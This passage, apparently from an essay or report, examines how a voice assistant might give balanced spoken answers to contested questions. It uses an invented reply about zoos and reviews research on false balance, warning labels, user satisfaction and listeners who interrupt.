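One spoken answer has little room for all these remedies, as this invented reply to "Should zoos exist?" shows. It gives both sides, names its sources and offers a follow-up.

> People disagree about this. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which represents zoos, says zoos' breeding programmes help save endangered species. The Born Free Foundation, which campaigns against keeping wild animals in captivity, says enclosures cannot meet the animals' needs. Each group has a stake in the debate. Would you like to hear how either side answers the other?

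| Part of the answer | Words |
|---|---|
| Stating that people disagree | 4 |
| Naming and describing the sources | 23 |
| Argument for zoos | 8 |
| Argument against zoos | 6 |
| Pointing out the sources' interests | 8 |
| Offering a follow-up | 11 |

Only 14 of the 60 words are arguments. At the speed of the synthetic voice in the SenseSeek recordings, the whole answer would take about 26 seconds. It leaves out how many species zoos have saved, how much conditions vary, what zoos contribute to education and research, and the view that zoos should improve rather than close. Both sources campaign for a position, and the answer has no room for independent evidence.

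Cutting the descriptions of the two groups and the sentence about their interests would free 19 words, enough for another short reason on each side. But a listener who had never heard of either group would then not know why it took its position. What the answer leaves out could also mislead listeners. In the hunting experiment, people were least accurate about aspects on which they or the viewpoint had taken no position. Someone who hears this answer might guess wrongly whether Born Free sees educational value in zoos.

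The follow-up question doesn't favour either side, unlike an offer to explain how zoos save species. It also postpones the replies to each argument, so a listener who says no hears two claims without any rebuttals. The answer still has to present one side first, though an assistant could vary which.

### When equal time misleads

Epstein and colleagues found that only alternating results fully prevented a shift in opinion, and suggested that election searches might need an equal-time rule. Such a rule is easy to defend for two candidates, but not for a question where most of the evidence supports one side.

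Ludolph and colleagues gave people search results that were half for vaccination and half against it, in random order. They added various warnings in the box that Google uses for quick facts. General warnings about misleading information had little or no effect on knowledge and attitudes. Warnings helped only when they came with clear factual information. This suggests that telling people to be careful won't undo the harm of an even split, but the experiment doesn't show how large that harm was, because it didn't compare an even split with one that reflected the evidence.

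People may even like a falsely balanced answer. In a companion study by Łajewska and colleagues, 96 people rated answers that were either accurate or contained errors, with or without a source. Errors and bad sources made little or no difference to their confidence or satisfaction. The researchers conclude that satisfaction depends mostly on an answer's diversity, not its accuracy. A company that tuned its assistant to please customers might therefore add a second side whether or not the evidence supported one.

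When asked whether cell phone radiation is safe, for example, an assistant could begin with what the research has found and then explain why some people still worry. Someone would first have to decide which questions deserve this treatment, and that decision could introduce its own bias.

### Listeners who don't want the other side

Balanced answers don't have to be much longer. In the Watergate example, the balanced version had 71 words and the single-view version 66, so length does little to explain why people were more satisfied with diverse answers. But those people were reading the answers, and listeners have less patience for long ones. In the student project described earlier, listeners also preferred a single source to several. No experiment appears to have compared how much listeners like short one-sided answers and longer balanced ones.

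People with strong views may be the hardest to reach. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) gave 257 such people search results on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Results slanted against a person's view led them to read more opposing content, but there was also a trend towards fewer interactions with the page. Of all participants, 19% opened no results.

The 19% includes people who saw different kinds of pages, so it doesn't show that opposing views drove them away. Some may just have wanted to finish. Cau and Tintarev found that stance labels increased the variety of what people read only after excluding this group, in an analysis they had not planned. If the labels put some people off, excluding those people would make the labels look more effective than they were.

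A listener who tells the assistant to stop hears nothing more, whereas a reader who leaves a results page may still have seen its titles. Starting with the argument that a person opposes may make them stop sooner, but leaving it until last gives them more time to stop before they reach it. An experiment that let listeners interrupt could show which order leads more people to stop before they have heard both sides.
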